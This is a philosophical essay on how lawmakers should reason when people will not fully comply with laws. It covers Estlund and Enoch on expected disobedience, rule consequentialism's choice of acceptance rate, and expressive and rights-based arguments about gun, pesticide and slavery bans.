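The gauge concerns what people may do, or may demand of others, when a society falls short of its ideal. One version is Moen's fair share, which caps what each household owes for the flood wall at $100 even when others refuse to pay. He compares this to Kant's Kingdom of Ends, an imagined community in which nobody treats anyone else merely as a means. Its rules also bind people who don't live in it, so lying is wrong in the real world even when it would do good. Rawls didn't want to go as far as Kant. Moen reports that Rawls thought ignoring consequences would be "irrational, crazy".

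On another version, how far a society falls short of the ideal determines how drastically its members may respond. In a nearly just society they might be limited to peaceful civil disobedience, while in a deeply unjust one they might be entitled to use force.

Neither version can simply copy the ideal. A perfectly just society would be peaceful, but that is no reason to forbid people to fight a tyrant. The usual answer is that a response should respect the values behind the ideal without imitating it in detail. But then those values determine both what the ideal is and what people may do, so the ideal is again an unnecessary step.

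The claim about distance can be tested with an example. Suppose a city lets its police search homes for illegal guns only when they have a warrant, and officials discover that gangs are shooting 500 people a year and not 50, as they had believed. That might justify wider powers of search. Now suppose that the figure of 50 was right all along, but a philosopher persuades the officials that a perfectly just city would have no fist fights either. The city is further from the ideal than they thought, yet the police have no better case for searching anyone's house for guns. What seems to matter is how bad things are and what a search would prevent. (The test isn't conclusive, because people who adopt a higher ideal often notice real wrongs that they had overlooked.)

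### Whose disobedience and whose decision

Estlund's argument shows that people can't escape a duty by predicting that they will neglect it. Enoch accepts this but replies that in politics the person who will disobey is usually not the person who has to decide.

He gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant, who decides whether to accept reviews on the professor's behalf. The professor still ought to take on the review and write it, and his laziness does not excuse him. But the assistant ought to decline, because she knows that he won't write it.

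She isn't making the best of a failing of her own, either. The professor declines, if he does, because he is about to violate another requirement, whereas she isn't violating any. She simply ought to refuse the invitation, so her requirement is not a concessive one. This is important to Enoch's case that Estlund has been "winning the battle, but he's been losing the war". It means that expected disobedience can make it false that the state ought to do something, even at the aspirational level, as long as the people who disobey are not the state.

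In his other main example, a child is drowning in a swimming pool, and a decent swimmer standing nearby ought to jump in. If a lifeguard is on duty, perhaps the swimmer no longer has to. But if the swimmer knows that the lifeguard won't jump, the duty returns because nobody else will save the child, not because the lifeguard is doing wrong by sitting still.

Enoch turns this into a general principle, which he calls Merely Circumstances. On this principle, other people's expected actions count like any other fact about the situation, and whether those actions would be wrong makes no difference in itself. In the pesticide case, a legislature would therefore treat smugglers the same way as locusts.

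Enoch supports the principle with an "appropriate question" test. We can find out whether a difference matters morally by imagining that a person about to act stops to ask about it, and considering whether her question is appropriate. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley may well ask how much suffering that would cause, but something is wrong with her if she asks whether any of the people on the track are analytic philosophers. At the pool, it is sensible to ask whether the lifeguard will jump, but not to say, "I know she won't, but would that be a breach of her duty?" Enoch insists that the hurry is not the only reason this question is odd.

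The test relies on intuition, and a drowning child is about as favourable a case for it as one could find. But the test gives a plausible result for a legislature too. A member needs to know how many farmers would go on spraying. If she already knows the number and what would follow from it, asking whether those farmers would be *wicked* to go on spraying won't help her work out how many workers the ban would protect, though it might help her decide how to punish the farmers.

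Lawmaking nearly always involves many agents. A legislature passes the ban, farmers decide whether to stop spraying, inspectors decide whether to take bribes, juries decide whether to convict, and a later legislature decides whether to keep paying for it. Any of them may fail in their duty, and each failure is part of the circumstances in which the others act. Enoch thinks this is what people really have in mind when they object that Marxism ignores human nature. People's tendency to favour themselves doesn't excuse them from behaving as they ought, but it matters a good deal to what the state ought to do. Similarly, when a town posts a lower speed limit because its drivers always go a little over, their habit is a reason for the lower limit but not a defence for speeding.

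The same reasoning can count against a legislature. Suppose that a pesticide ban would work well with 500 inspectors, and that the legislature could afford to hire them but won't. Like the professor, it can't use its own refusal as an argument that it has no duty to pass and fund the ban. The most it can say is that a ban without inspectors would be worse than no ban. A single member who has no power over the budget is more like the assistant, and she can vote against the bill because it will never be enforced without having failed in anything herself.

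### When the lawmakers are also the lawbreakers

Enoch's reply depends on the people who make a rule being different from those who break it, but sometimes they are the same people. In Build and Comply, a single society builds the institutions and then violates them. Suppose the owners of a village's 20 fishing boats vote on whether to stop fishing for a month so that the stock can recover. Fifteen of them will keep fishing whatever the result. If the other five stay in harbour, they lose a month's income and save hardly any fish.

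Enoch calls cases of this sort "entangled", since each owner is a separate agent and also part of the group that decides. He advises asking separately what the group ought to do and what each owner ought to do. The village as a whole ought to adopt the closed season and keep to it, and its unwillingness is no excuse. An owner who would keep to it can treat the other fifteen as part of the circumstances and vote no. One of the fifteen ought to vote yes and leave his boat in harbour, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he would break the rule. When several of these questions apply to the same person, Enoch says that the final answer will be "a complex and messy function" of them all. He denies that anything more can be said that is both general and informative.

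Suppose the village is a single agent. In voting, it then faces the same problem as Professor Procrastinate, and an actualist will say that it ought to vote no because it is going to fish anyway. The honest owner reached the same verdict by taking what the others would do as given. Only a possibilist will say that the village ought to vote yes, because voting yes is the first step of the best course open to it.

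Inferring the right law directly from the ideal therefore requires two assumptions. The first is that the lawmakers and the lawbreakers form one agent, which is rarely true of a national legislature and the smugglers it is worried about. The second is that an agent must take the first step of the best plan even when it won't take the second. This implies that the professor should agree to do the review, which is the answer the example was meant to make uncomfortable.

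### Whether wrongdoers set everyone else's duties

If other people's wrongdoing counts as just another circumstance, anyone willing to do wrong can change what everyone else has to do. If a lifeguard refuses to leave her chair, for example, a bystander who can swim has to attempt the rescue. Opponents of a law could even defeat it by announcing that they intended to break it.

Enoch would not deny that wrongdoers have this effect, but his principle limits it. Lawbreakers don't change their own duties by breaking the law. Other people may still resent and blame them, because the principle covers only actions, not attitudes. Giving in to disobedience can also encourage more of it, and that consequence counts too. A legislature that drops every bill people threaten to defy will soon face more threats, so it may be right to enact and enforce a law that wouldn't be worth enacting if it didn't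 discourage future defiance.

The two considerations sometimes conflict. Enoch's example is a university deciding whether to treat mothers differently from fathers when it awards tenure, given that women commonly do an unjustly large share of the work at home. The university has good reason to take this into account and good reason not to make it seem legitimate. Enoch doesn't think there is a general way to decide which reason should take priority.

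A different objection is that it is unfair to make people do more because others fail to do their share. Liam Murphy argued in a 2000 book that nobody has to give more to people in need than they would have to if everyone gave their share. Enoch first applies his test to someone deciding how much to give to famine relief. She knows how much others will give and how much need will remain. It would be strange for her to ask whether another donor's small gift was a breach of duty or the right amount for him. Enoch then points out that Murphy's complaint is about fairness among the donors, who in Murphy's view share the duty as a group. Even if they do, each donor may also individually owe something to the person who is starving.

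This is persuasive about famine and drowning children. Fairness may matter more when a state *forces* some people to suffer for others' disobedience, as a gun ban would if it left law-abiding owners defenceless against robbers who had kept their guns. But this unfairness is a reason against enacting a law that many people will evade, so it doesn't support the argument from perfect obedience.

Enoch also applies the principle only to third parties, so the way one person should treat a second doesn't depend on whether a third is acting wrongly. The principle doesn't cover how the state may treat the wrongdoer, or perhaps what anyone may do to an attacker in self-defence. Some cases are hard to classify. If a shop is losing customers because of an employee and the owner wants to dismiss him, it seems to matter whether the customers want better service or are racists.

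Legislatures face both difficulties. Suppose that a ban leads to 300 extra poisonings from a smuggled pesticide. If the victims are labourers who had no say in what their employer sprayed, they are third parties and every poisoning counts in full. If the victims are the smugglers, some people will say that the harm should count for less, and Enoch's principle doesn't settle whether they are right. The shop example has a political counterpart in a town that considers banning a peaceful march because a mob would attack it. The town can predict the mob's violence, but many people would think it wrong to treat that violence like bad weather, since a ban would burden the very people whom the mob wants to silence.

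### Estlund's answer

Estlund has told Enoch in correspondence that the argument from many agents doesn't, strictly speaking, contradict anything he holds. He explained that his work is about a single agent, society, and whether its violations can refute requirements that apply to it. Enoch replies that work of this kind should state its limits clearly, and that he knows of no reason to treat that one agent as special.

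The *Precis*, published two years after Enoch's paper, argues instead that a requirement of justice might not apply to any agent. Estlund describes two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die painlessly unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor is going to play golf whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will close the wound, and Patch has no wound to close. The patient seems to have been wronged, but neither doctor, taken alone, had a duty to do anything else.

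His solution is a "plural requirement", which applies to the combination of their acts and not to either doctor. To say that there is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches is to say three things:

- If Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch.
- If Patch stitches, Slice is obliged to cut.
- It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

The third clause is needed because two doctors on a golf course violate neither of the other two. Its "ought" doesn't obligate anyone, and Estlund admits that he hasn't yet defined it.

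This concedes a good deal to Enoch. What each doctor should do depends on what the other will do, just as the assistant's duty depended on the professor. Enoch and Estlund still disagree about the third clause. Enoch wrote that if a part of political philosophy isn't addressed to any agent, everyone's expected behaviour is relevant to it, because there is nobody whose "I'm not going to" could be dismissed as a bad excuse. Estlund has to deny this. On his account it ought to be the case that the doctors save the patient, even if both are certain to be playing golf. Whether he is right depends on whether there can be a moral requirement that nobody in particular is under, which Estlund himself finds puzzling.

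A legislature doesn't need to know the answer before it votes. It is in Slice's position, and the people who would have to obey the law are in Patch's. If they aren't going to do their part and the law would do harm without their compliance, the legislature shouldn't pass it, even if it ought to be the case that everyone does their part.

Estlund thinks such an ideal can be worth understanding even if understanding it has no practical results. A demand for practical results would also count against higher mathematics and cosmology. He thinks understanding justice is part of caring about it in an informed way. A citizen who opposes a gun ban because robbers would ignore it can still recognise that the robbers' victims are owed something better than the best law available. Enoch is happy for philosophers to study ideals because they find them interesting, but he thinks a theory that can't help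 someone who asks "What ought I to do?" hardly counts as political philosophy.

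## The view that rules are judged by how well they work when most people accept them

Rule consequentialists say that an act is wrong if the best moral code forbids it, and that the best code is the one that would do the most good if people generally accepted it. Act consequentialists, by contrast, say that an act is wrong if the person could have done something else with better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind determines what the rules should be, but that people should just follow them in everyday life.

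General acceptance falls between the perfect obedience Rawls assumed and the actual behaviour Huemer wants legislators to predict. Supporters of a law who can't claim that everyone would obey it might still say it would work well if most people accepted it. Whether that is a good argument depends on what share of people counts as "most", and on why anyone should assume that share would accept the law.

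### Accepting a rule and obeying it

In early versions of the theory, the merit of a code depended on what would happen if everyone *complied* with it. In most later versions, it depends on what would happen if people *accepted* it. According to Smith in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, someone who accepts a code is disposed to obey it, to feel guilty when she breaks it and to resent others who break it, and she believes these dispositions are justified. A driver who accepts a speed limit may still break it when she is late, while another who thinks the limit is absurd may obey it because he has seen a police car.

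Acceptance has effects that obedience alone doesn't. Hooker (2020) points out in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that a rule against taking a special interest in one's own children would distress many parents before they had done anything to obey it. Getting people to accept a code also takes time and effort, especially if the code is complicated or demanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code would produce 5 more units of benefit than a simple one once people had accepted it, but the burden of teaching it would be 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code. The simple code is therefore better by 1 unit overall.

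### Which rate of acceptance to assume

Suppose a village is troubled by thieves and has time to teach its people only one of two rules. Rule A is to take a turn guarding the village at night and stay awake. The village has four gates with one guard each, and thieves get in if any guard is asleep. Keeping them out every night is worth 100. If a share *a* of the villagers accept the rule and the rest sleep through their turns, the chance that all four guards are awake is *a*⁴, so rule A is worth 100*a*⁴. Rule B is to bolt one's own door. It is worth 80 if everyone accepts it and proportionally less if fewer people do, so it is worth 80*a*.

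| Share who accept the rule | Value of rule A | Value of rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 80 |
| 95% | 81 | 76 |
| 90% | 66 | 72 |
| 60% | 13 | 48 |
| 30% | 1 | 24 |
| Average over all rates from 0% to 100% | 20 | 40 |

The rules are equally good at an acceptance rate of about 93%. Rule A is better above that rate, and rule B is better below it.

The simplest proposal is to assume full acceptance, which favours rule A. *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions* lists Teemu Toppinen as defending this version in 2016. It fits the idea that moral rules are for everybody. But if everyone accepted the rules against theft and assault so deeply that nobody broke them, rules about punishment would do no good. Teaching them would still take time and effort, so the best code wouldn't include any. That code would then give a real society no guidance on what to do about thieves.

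Hooker therefore assumes that about 90% of people in each new generation accept the code. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) quote his two reasons in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*: the rate should be close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, and far enough below it that the problems of partial compliance don't look incidental. At 90%, the village should teach rule B.

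The obvious objection is that 90% is arbitrary. Ridge (2006) argues in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that a theory that assumes 100% acceptance is utopian and one that assumes any lower rate is arbitrary. Hooker's two reasons would support 95% about as well as 90%, and at 95% the village should teach rule A. Hooker and Fletcher concede that the reasons don't compel the choice of 90%, but they think this hardly matters if the resulting rules have no implausible implications. That may be true of rules against murder and theft, which do well at any rate near 90%, but the choice of rate determines which rule the village should teach.

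Ridge's own proposal is to average how well each code does across every rate of acceptance. This favours rule B by 40 to 20. It privileges no single rate, and it requires a code to do reasonably well when few people accept it. But one unusual figure can badly distort an average. Hooker and Fletcher compare two codes at three rates of acceptance. One is worth 100 at all three. The other is worth 323 if everybody accepts it, but −10 if half of people or only 1% do. The second has the higher average, 101, even if there is no chance that everybody will accept it.

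Ridge's average gives the right answer about the village if acceptance is likely to be low, but it would give the same answer if acceptance were certain to be 98%, because it gives equal weight to a village where 3% of people accept the rule and one where 93% do.

Smith suggests comparing codes, each at the acceptance rate where it works best. She imagines one generation deciding what to teach the next. It can influence how many people accept a code by teaching it more or less harshly, but persuading the last few may not be worth it. So it should pick the code with the highest value at its best rate, and aim for that rate. If teaching has no drawbacks, this favours rule A, which is worth 100 at its best. The proposal's weakness is that the teachers may miss their target. If they aim for 100% acceptance and get 60%, rule A is worth only 13, and the village would have been much better off with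 bolted doors.

### Weighting each rate by its probability

All of these proposals leave out how likely each rate is. In *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, Tobia proposes weighting each rate by its probability and describes the result as "an ideal code for a real world". The code is worth the sum of *p*(*a*) × *u*(*a*) over all rates, where *p*(*a*) is the probability of rate *a* and *u*(*a*) is the code's expected value at that rate.

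Suppose that whichever rule the village teaches, either everyone will accept it or only 60% will. If the chance that everyone accepts it is *p*, rule A is worth 100*p* + 13(1 − *p*) and rule B is worth 80*p* + 48(1 − *p*). Rule A is better only if *p* is more than about 64%.

The probabilities may also differ between the rules. Perhaps the villagers enjoy guard duty because they can talk to their friends, but think it unfriendly to bolt a door against the neighbours. If 90% would accept rule A and only 60% would accept rule B, rule A is worth 66 and rule B is worth 48. Rule A is worth more, although rule B is better when both rules have 90% acceptance and when both have 60%. Comparing two rules at the same rate is a mistake if people won't accept them at the same rate.

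Tobia overlooks one consequence of this. His claim that his theory always prefers a code that does better than its rivals at every rate of acceptance is true only if the codes are equally likely to reach each rate. Suppose a third rule is worth 70*a*, less than rule B at every rate above zero. If 80% of villagers would accept the third rule and 60% would accept rule B, the third rule is worth 56 and rule B is still worth 48, so the theory prefers the third rule.

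The main objection to weighting by probability is that nobody has the information it requires. Hooker and Fletcher complained that comparing just three codes by Ridge's method takes more than 300 calculations, and Tobia's method needs a probability for every one of them. Tobia answers that expected values are designed for cases where people are uncertain, and that a society can divide up the work. Rough estimates may also be enough, because the village only needs to know whether the chance that everyone will accept the rule is above or below 64%.

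Some philosophers now judge a code by the expected results of *teaching* it to everyone, knowing that some people will learn it badly or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an advantage that this approach doesn't require saying exactly how many people will reject the code. But an estimate of the results of teaching a code still has to include what those people will do.

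### What the others do instead

Smith thinks this last problem is fatal to every version of the theory, including her own. Someone who rejects a rule that debtors must repay all their debts might follow a nearly identical rule with an exception for the very poor, or he might kill his creditors. A 60% acceptance rate doesn't specify which of these the other 40% would do.

She gives an example in which which code is better depends on what we assume about the people who reject it. In each case, half of the people accept the code and half reject it. If those who reject it follow their own interests, the results are worth 160 under the first code and 175 under the second. If they follow the society's existing morality instead, the results are worth 80 under the first code and 70 under the second. Huemer's argument about gun bans similarly depends on which owners keep their guns and what they do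 with them.

Smith's other objection is that even perfect obedience may not have a definite result. Suppose three factories stand beside a river. It will be badly polluted if two or more of them discharge their waste, but can absorb the waste of one. Burning the waste costs more. A sensible code might say:

- If both of the others are discharging, discharge too, since burning yours won't save the river.
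- If exactly one of the others is discharging, burn yours.
- If neither of the others is discharging, discharge yours, since the river can take it.

If all three factories discharge, each obeys the first rule and the river is polluted. If two burn their waste and one discharges, all three still obey the code, but the river is healthy. So the question "What would happen if everyone obeyed?" has two answers. Smith concludes that a code with rules like these has no definite expected value, and she thinks rule consequentialists need such rules to deal with partial compliance.

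This goes too far if we can estimate how likely each pattern is. If the factories are all discharging now, they will probably continue, because none of them can save the river alone. We can include that in a forecast, just as we can include what people who reject a rule are likely to do. Smith doubts that anyone can make such forecasts reliably, especially about the distant future. That is a serious problem for a theory about the best moral code for each new generation, but less serious for a legislature considering one pesticide ban, which can ask what these farmers will probably spray next year.

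### The disaster objection

The code that works best when most people accept it may be dangerous to follow when they don't. Kuznicki's pacifists, for example, would need no exception for self-defence if everyone were a pacifist, but keeping to their rule among fascists would be catastrophic. Critics say that rule consequentialists have to approve of keeping to the rule even then, because they tell people to follow the ideal code whatever the results.

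Assuming that 90% of people accept the rules removes part of the problem, because a code for a society with some violent people will include rules for dealing with them. Hooker deals with the rest by adding a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules when they conflict. A review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the standard example of a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Because preventing disaster takes priority, the rule against lying doesn't oblige anyone to tell him.

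Hooker's own test justifies this exception, so it isn't just a way to rescue the theory. Threats of disaster arise even when 90% of people accept good rules, and a code that lets people prevent them has better results than one that doesn't. The same test rules out letting people break a rule whenever doing so would produce slightly more good. People easily persuade themselves that an exception applies to them, and people wouldn't feel safe with neighbours who might steal whenever they thought it was for the best.

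Hooker admits that it is vague what counts as a disaster under this exception, and Woollard (2022), in *Hooker’s rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions*, reports that Hooker thinks such vagueness is acceptable in a moral theory. Hooker also limits how much anyone must sacrifice to prevent a disaster, because a more demanding rule would be too great a burden to teach. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that the burden of teaching does not set such a limit when the survival of humanity is at stake.

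The more important gap for lawmaking is that many bad results aren't disasters. The ban in the pesticide case was worth −30 under the second set of probabilities. That is a reason not to enact it, but it is hardly a disaster, so the disaster rule might not apply.

Another of Hooker's rules would probably apply, though. It tells people to do good for others, up to a limit on how much they must sacrifice. Hooker and Fletcher use it to answer one of Ridge's examples. Trying to convert other people to good moral rules seems overbearing if 90% of them already accept the rules, but it might be necessary if only 60% do. Ridge thought a code designed for 90% acceptance would forbid such attempts in both societies. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the rule about doing good requires people to try to convert others if this would help enough and nothing else would help more. A legislator who follows the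 same rule has a reason to vote against a ban she expects to do harm.

### From moral codes to laws

A theory about which acts are wrong doesn't directly determine which laws to enact. Someone who argues that the legislature should enact a law because it would work well if 90% of people accepted it is still making the disputed inference, just with a lower rate of acceptance. The argument also needs the premise that enacting the law would lead about 90% of people to accept it. Hooker assumes 90% acceptance in order to choose between moral codes, and he doesn't predict that any statute would reach it.

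Rule consequentialists can reject this inference on their own terms. Voting for a law is an act, so they should ask what rule the best code would have for legislators. One candidate is "Enact any law that would do good if 90% of people accepted it." If nine in ten legislators accept this rule, they will enact drug bans that enrich gangs and pesticide bans that enrich smugglers, because they will ignore how many people will really obey. A rule to enact laws with good expected effects would probably do better, at least if combined with rules against lying and breaking promises. So rule consequentialists can assume 90% acceptance when they assess the legislators' rule without requiring legislators to assume 90% obedience when they assess a law.

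There are two other reasons why the best moral code is a poor model for a statute. A legislature can use police to make people obey rules they don't accept, and it has to deal with what people already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the theory should recommend the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, and so should ignore the cost of persuading racists to give up the rules they grew up with. Otherwise racism would count as a reason against a non-racist code. But a legislature that outlawed segregation in Mississippi should have expected more resistance than one in Michigan. That would be a reason to provide more money for enforcement, but it wouldn't make segregation any more acceptable.

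If supporters of a law replace the assumed 90% with probabilities and count what people who disobey will do, they are calculating the law's expected effect. Tobia's formula, applied to rates of obedience, gives the same kind of sum as the one for the pesticide ban. Kugelberg and Stemplowska similarly say that even a utilitarian, who always wants as much well-being as possible, has to determine whether a particular way of increasing it would work when only some people comply.

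The part of rule consequentialism that remains after this is mainly about the people who have to follow the rules. It implies that a villager who falls asleep at the gate has done wrong even if no thieves came that night, and that he can't excuse himself by saying he never accepted the rule. It also gives legislators a reason to keep laws simple and predictable. A law with an exception for every case where breaking it would do some good would be harder to learn, and people would be less confident that others would obey it.

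## The view that a ban can be right or wrong whatever its effect

Suppose a government controls its capital but has little power in the mountains, where landowners keep several thousand people as slaves. It could outlaw slavery, but it expects the ban to free almost nobody for years. Most people would say it should outlaw slavery anyway. They wouldn't say the same about a pesticide ban that farmers were going to ignore. Someone who judges laws only by their effects could look for a benefit of the slavery ban, such as encouraging slaves to escape. But many people would think the ban was right even without such a benefit.

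### What a law expresses

One explanation is that communities use laws to condemn things as well as to prevent them. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, describes the condemning function as "making statements" rather than controlling behaviour directly.

Anderson and Pildes argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* that an action expresses a state of mind if people can recognise that state of mind in it, whether or not anyone meant to communicate it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, even though she wants to hide it. If legislators denied black citizens the vote merely to please white voters, their law would express contempt even if none of them felt any. What a law expresses depends on how it fits with the community's history and other practices, so legislators can't settle its meaning by announcing what they intended.

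Anderson and Pildes hold that people and governments should act in ways that express the right attitudes towards others, such as equal respect. Whether an action does this depends largely on the reasons for it. Someone who stays away from his mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her acts well, but he would be callous if he stayed away to spare himself unpleasantness. A person can also suffer an "expressive harm", which comes from the attitude behind an action. Beer bottles blown onto your lawn by the wind are only litter, but if your neighbours toss them there, they also insult you.

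This helps explain the difference between the slavery ban and the pesticide ban. Where slavery is legal, slaves are wronged both by being held captive and by living under a state that treats their captivity as acceptable. A ban could end the second wrong before it frees anyone.

But Anderson and Pildes still think results matter, and they call the view that results are irrelevant "an absurd position". People show concern for others largely by trying to bring about good results for them. Expressing the right attitude constrains how to pursue other goals, much as grammar constrains how to speak. People don't talk in order to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible, and likewise a legislature shouldn't enact a ban just to express an attitude.

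The hospital example can also be used against the claim that a government must always ban a grave wrong. Suppose the landowners would respond to a ban by killing any slave who might testify against them. A government that doesn't ban slavery for this reason is like the son with the infection. Outsiders might still take its silence as approval, but that would be a reason to condemn slavery in some other way and to pay for rescues, and hardly a reason to pass a ban that would get the slaves killed.

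Poor enforcement can undermine the message too. *Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that much of a law's expressive impact depends on its enforcement. Similarly, Anderson and Pildes point out that if a father never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her, we say that he doesn't love her. If a government outlaws slavery but never sends an officer into the mountains, we might likewise conclude that it doesn't care about the people enslaved there. The expressive argument is therefore a better defense of a ban that the government tries but mostly fails to enforce than of one it never intends to enforce.

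Sunstein thinks the expressive function of law makes most sense as a way of changing social norms, and that legislatures shouldn't enact statements with bad consequences, however noble they seem. Suppose 1,000 children work in carpet workshops, where 5% are injured each year, making 50 injuries. A ban gets 300 of them out, but the other 700 move to hidden workshops where the risk is 10%, so injuries rise to 70. (Schooling for the children who left might still outweigh the 20 extra injuries.) If the ban also persuades enough parents that children belong in school, the number in hidden workshops might fall below 500, which would bring injuries below the original 50. On Sunstein's view, a legislature has to predict whether parents will change their minds, so the statement is mostly part of the law's expected effect.

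People arguing about values can also slip back into assuming that everyone would obey a ban. Wells (2019), in *The Path to Gun Control in America Goes through Political Philosophy*, thinks American supporters of gun control rely too much on statistics about lives saved. Guns killed about 36,000 people in the United States in 2015, but that was little more than 1% of all deaths, and he doubts that a risk that small moves many voters. He thinks the dispute is about how citizens should relate to the state. Some people want the government to let good citizens protect themselves, while others want it to guarantee their security so that they can live as civilians. He advises supporters of gun control to show that a society without guns would be better, not just safer.

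This may be good political advice, but a ban would produce a society without guns only if everyone obeyed it. If robbers kept their guns and frightened householders bought theirs on the black market, few people would be living as civilians in Wells's sense. Even if the goal is civic peace rather than safety, we still need to ask whether enacting a ban would achieve it. The values also conflict, since Wells grants that carrying a gun makes some people feel less dependent on the state and more in possession of their rights as citizens. Some people might see a ban as an expression of trust in public protection, while others might see it as contempt for self-reliance.

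### Punishing people to make a point

Enforcing a criminal law also means sending people to prison. Huemer imagines a woman whose violent, estranged husband has threatened to kill her. Guns are illegal and the police can't protect her, so she buys one on the black market. The police catch her, the court rejects her explanation, and she goes to jail. Someone who defends the ban as a statement has to explain why she should be jailed so that other people can make that statement.

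Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of law and longstanding critic of drug prohibition, has developed this worry into a general objection to ineffective criminal laws. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he argues that people have a right not to be punished, which the state may override only with a good enough justification. Among other conditions, the law must serve a substantial state interest, directly advance it, and be no more extensive than necessary. It isn't enough for legislators to hope that a law will work. If a drug ban doesn't reduce the harm it is meant to, the state has imprisoned people under it without adequate reason.

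A defender of the expressive argument could reply that the aim was to condemn drug use, and that enacting the ban achieved this. But any legislature could say the same about any law, so Husak's second condition would no longer rule anything out. His third condition would still be hard to meet, because a government can condemn drug use through public campaigns, taxes or a formal resolution without imprisoning drug users.

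Prison may be the only adequate way to condemn some acts. A country that jailed thieves but merely sent slaveholders a disapproving letter would express something appalling about slaves. A slaveholder also deserves punishment for what he has done to them, whether or not it deters anyone else. (Husak has argued elsewhere that desert alone may not justify the costs of a penal system, so even here he might ask what else the punishment achieves.)

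A collector who keeps a rifle in a locked cabinet is in a different position. He hasn't threatened anyone, and the state forbids him to own the rifle only because some other owners will shoot people. If the ban doesn't reduce shootings, it is hard to see what he has done to deserve prison, apart from disobeying a law with no other justification. Husak's objection is therefore strongest against bans on possessing things that are dangerous because of what people may do with them. Such a ban must reduce harm at least somewhat before the state may punish anyone for breaking it. The expressive argument can add to the case for the ban, but it can't replace evidence that the ban will work.

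### Rights and the bar a ban must clear

Unlike Husak's objection, which depends on a right not to be punished, Huemer's main argument against gun bans depends on a right of self-defence and would apply even if nobody went to prison. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he imagines that a killer breaks into a house whose owner has a gun and would use it to save herself, but an accomplice takes the gun away and the killer murders her. Huemer thinks the accomplice's act is nearly as wrong as murder. He thinks a government that bans guns is also an accomplice, since it can predict that some people will die because it took away the weapons that would have saved them.

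Huemer adds a well-known case about a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. Almost everyone thinks the sheriff should refuse, even though several other innocent people will be hurt. Huemer would let the sheriff frame the man to prevent a third world war, so he doesn't treat rights as absolute. But because of cases like this, he requires a gun ban to do many times more good than harm.

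A right that raises the bar for a ban makes the level of obedience more important, as the invented town with 10,000 gun owners shows. On the more favourable assumption, the ban there prevented 17 killings and led to eight others, saving nine lives on balance. It prevented only about twice as many killings as it caused, so it would fail Huemer's test. If everyone had obeyed, it would have prevented all 100 shootings and led to at most 10 other killings, a ratio of at least ten to one, which might be enough to pass.

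Nicholas Dixon, a philosopher who supports banning handguns, replies that gun crimes violate people's rights too, and that the state has a duty to protect people from them. Huemer answers that the sheriff may not frame anyone, even though he also has a duty to protect the town and the rioters would also violate their victims' rights. Similarly, a lifeguard's duty to take risks to save swimmers doesn't entitle him to force bystanders into dangerous water.

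Dixon also agrees with McMahan that what matters is security from attack, so a ban that makes each person safer violates nobody's rights. Huemer answers that some people would be in more danger. A woman whose violent ex-husband outweighs her by fifty pounds needs a gun even if he doesn't have one, and a man who has to walk home through gang territory may need one too. In 1972, Ruth Bunnell told the San Jose police that her estranged husband was on his way to murder her. They told her to call back when he arrived, and he stabbed her to death before she could.

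This reply doesn't depend on people evading a gun ban. Even if everyone obeyed it, the ex-husband could still use his fists or a knife. So Huemer's argument from rights counts against a perfectly obeyed ban as well as the partly obeyed one that would actually result.

A government might say that it doesn't know whom a ban will harm, and that the ban improves each person's chances as far as it can tell. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer responds by changing the sheriff example. The sheriff now fabricates evidence against the owner of a car with a particular licence plate, without knowing who that is. From his point of view, each villager is more likely to be hurt in the riot than to own the car. Framing the owner seems just as wrong as before, and it would be strange if it became wrong only when the sheriff learned the owner's name.

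Crummett and Swenson accept that a ban would make some people less safe. They defend the weaker claim that a ban doesn't violate anyone's right to security if it raises each person's *expected* safety, given what the government knows. Their main example, adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, has six tracks with a runaway trolley on each. Each track has one suitcase on it and another on a footbridge above it, and one of the two has a person inside. Pushing the suitcase off the footbridge stops the trolley but kills anyone in that suitcase. Five of the six people are on the tracks and one is on a footbridge, but nobody knows which person is on the footbridge.

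On each track, pushing gives the person a five in six chance of surviving, and not pushing gives them a one in six chance. Pushing seems right on each track, since it is best for whoever is there. Pushing on all six will kill one person who would have lived and save five who would have died. Crummett and Swenson argue that if this violates nobody's right to security, neither does a gun ban that, on the government's evidence, improves everyone's chances.

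Their example seems closer to a gun ban than the licence-plate case does. The sheriff uses an innocent person's punishment to calm the rioters, whereas a gun ban can work without anyone being defenceless. But an important difference from the trolleys is that taking away someone's gun usually makes *that person* less safe from crime, and any gain in their safety comes from disarming other people.

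Crummett and Swenson answer with a case about an exchange. Abby is about to receive a shotgun and Bob a rifle, though each needs the other's weapon:

| What happens to the guns | Abby's chance of survival | Bob's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abby gets the shotgun and Bob the rifle | 25% | 25% |
| They swap | 75% | 75% |
| Bob gets both | 5% | 90% |

By itself, giving Abby's shotgun to Bob makes her less safe, but the whole exchange makes her much safer. She would have done even better with both guns, but that would be unfair to Bob, so she can't claim on that basis that her rights were violated.

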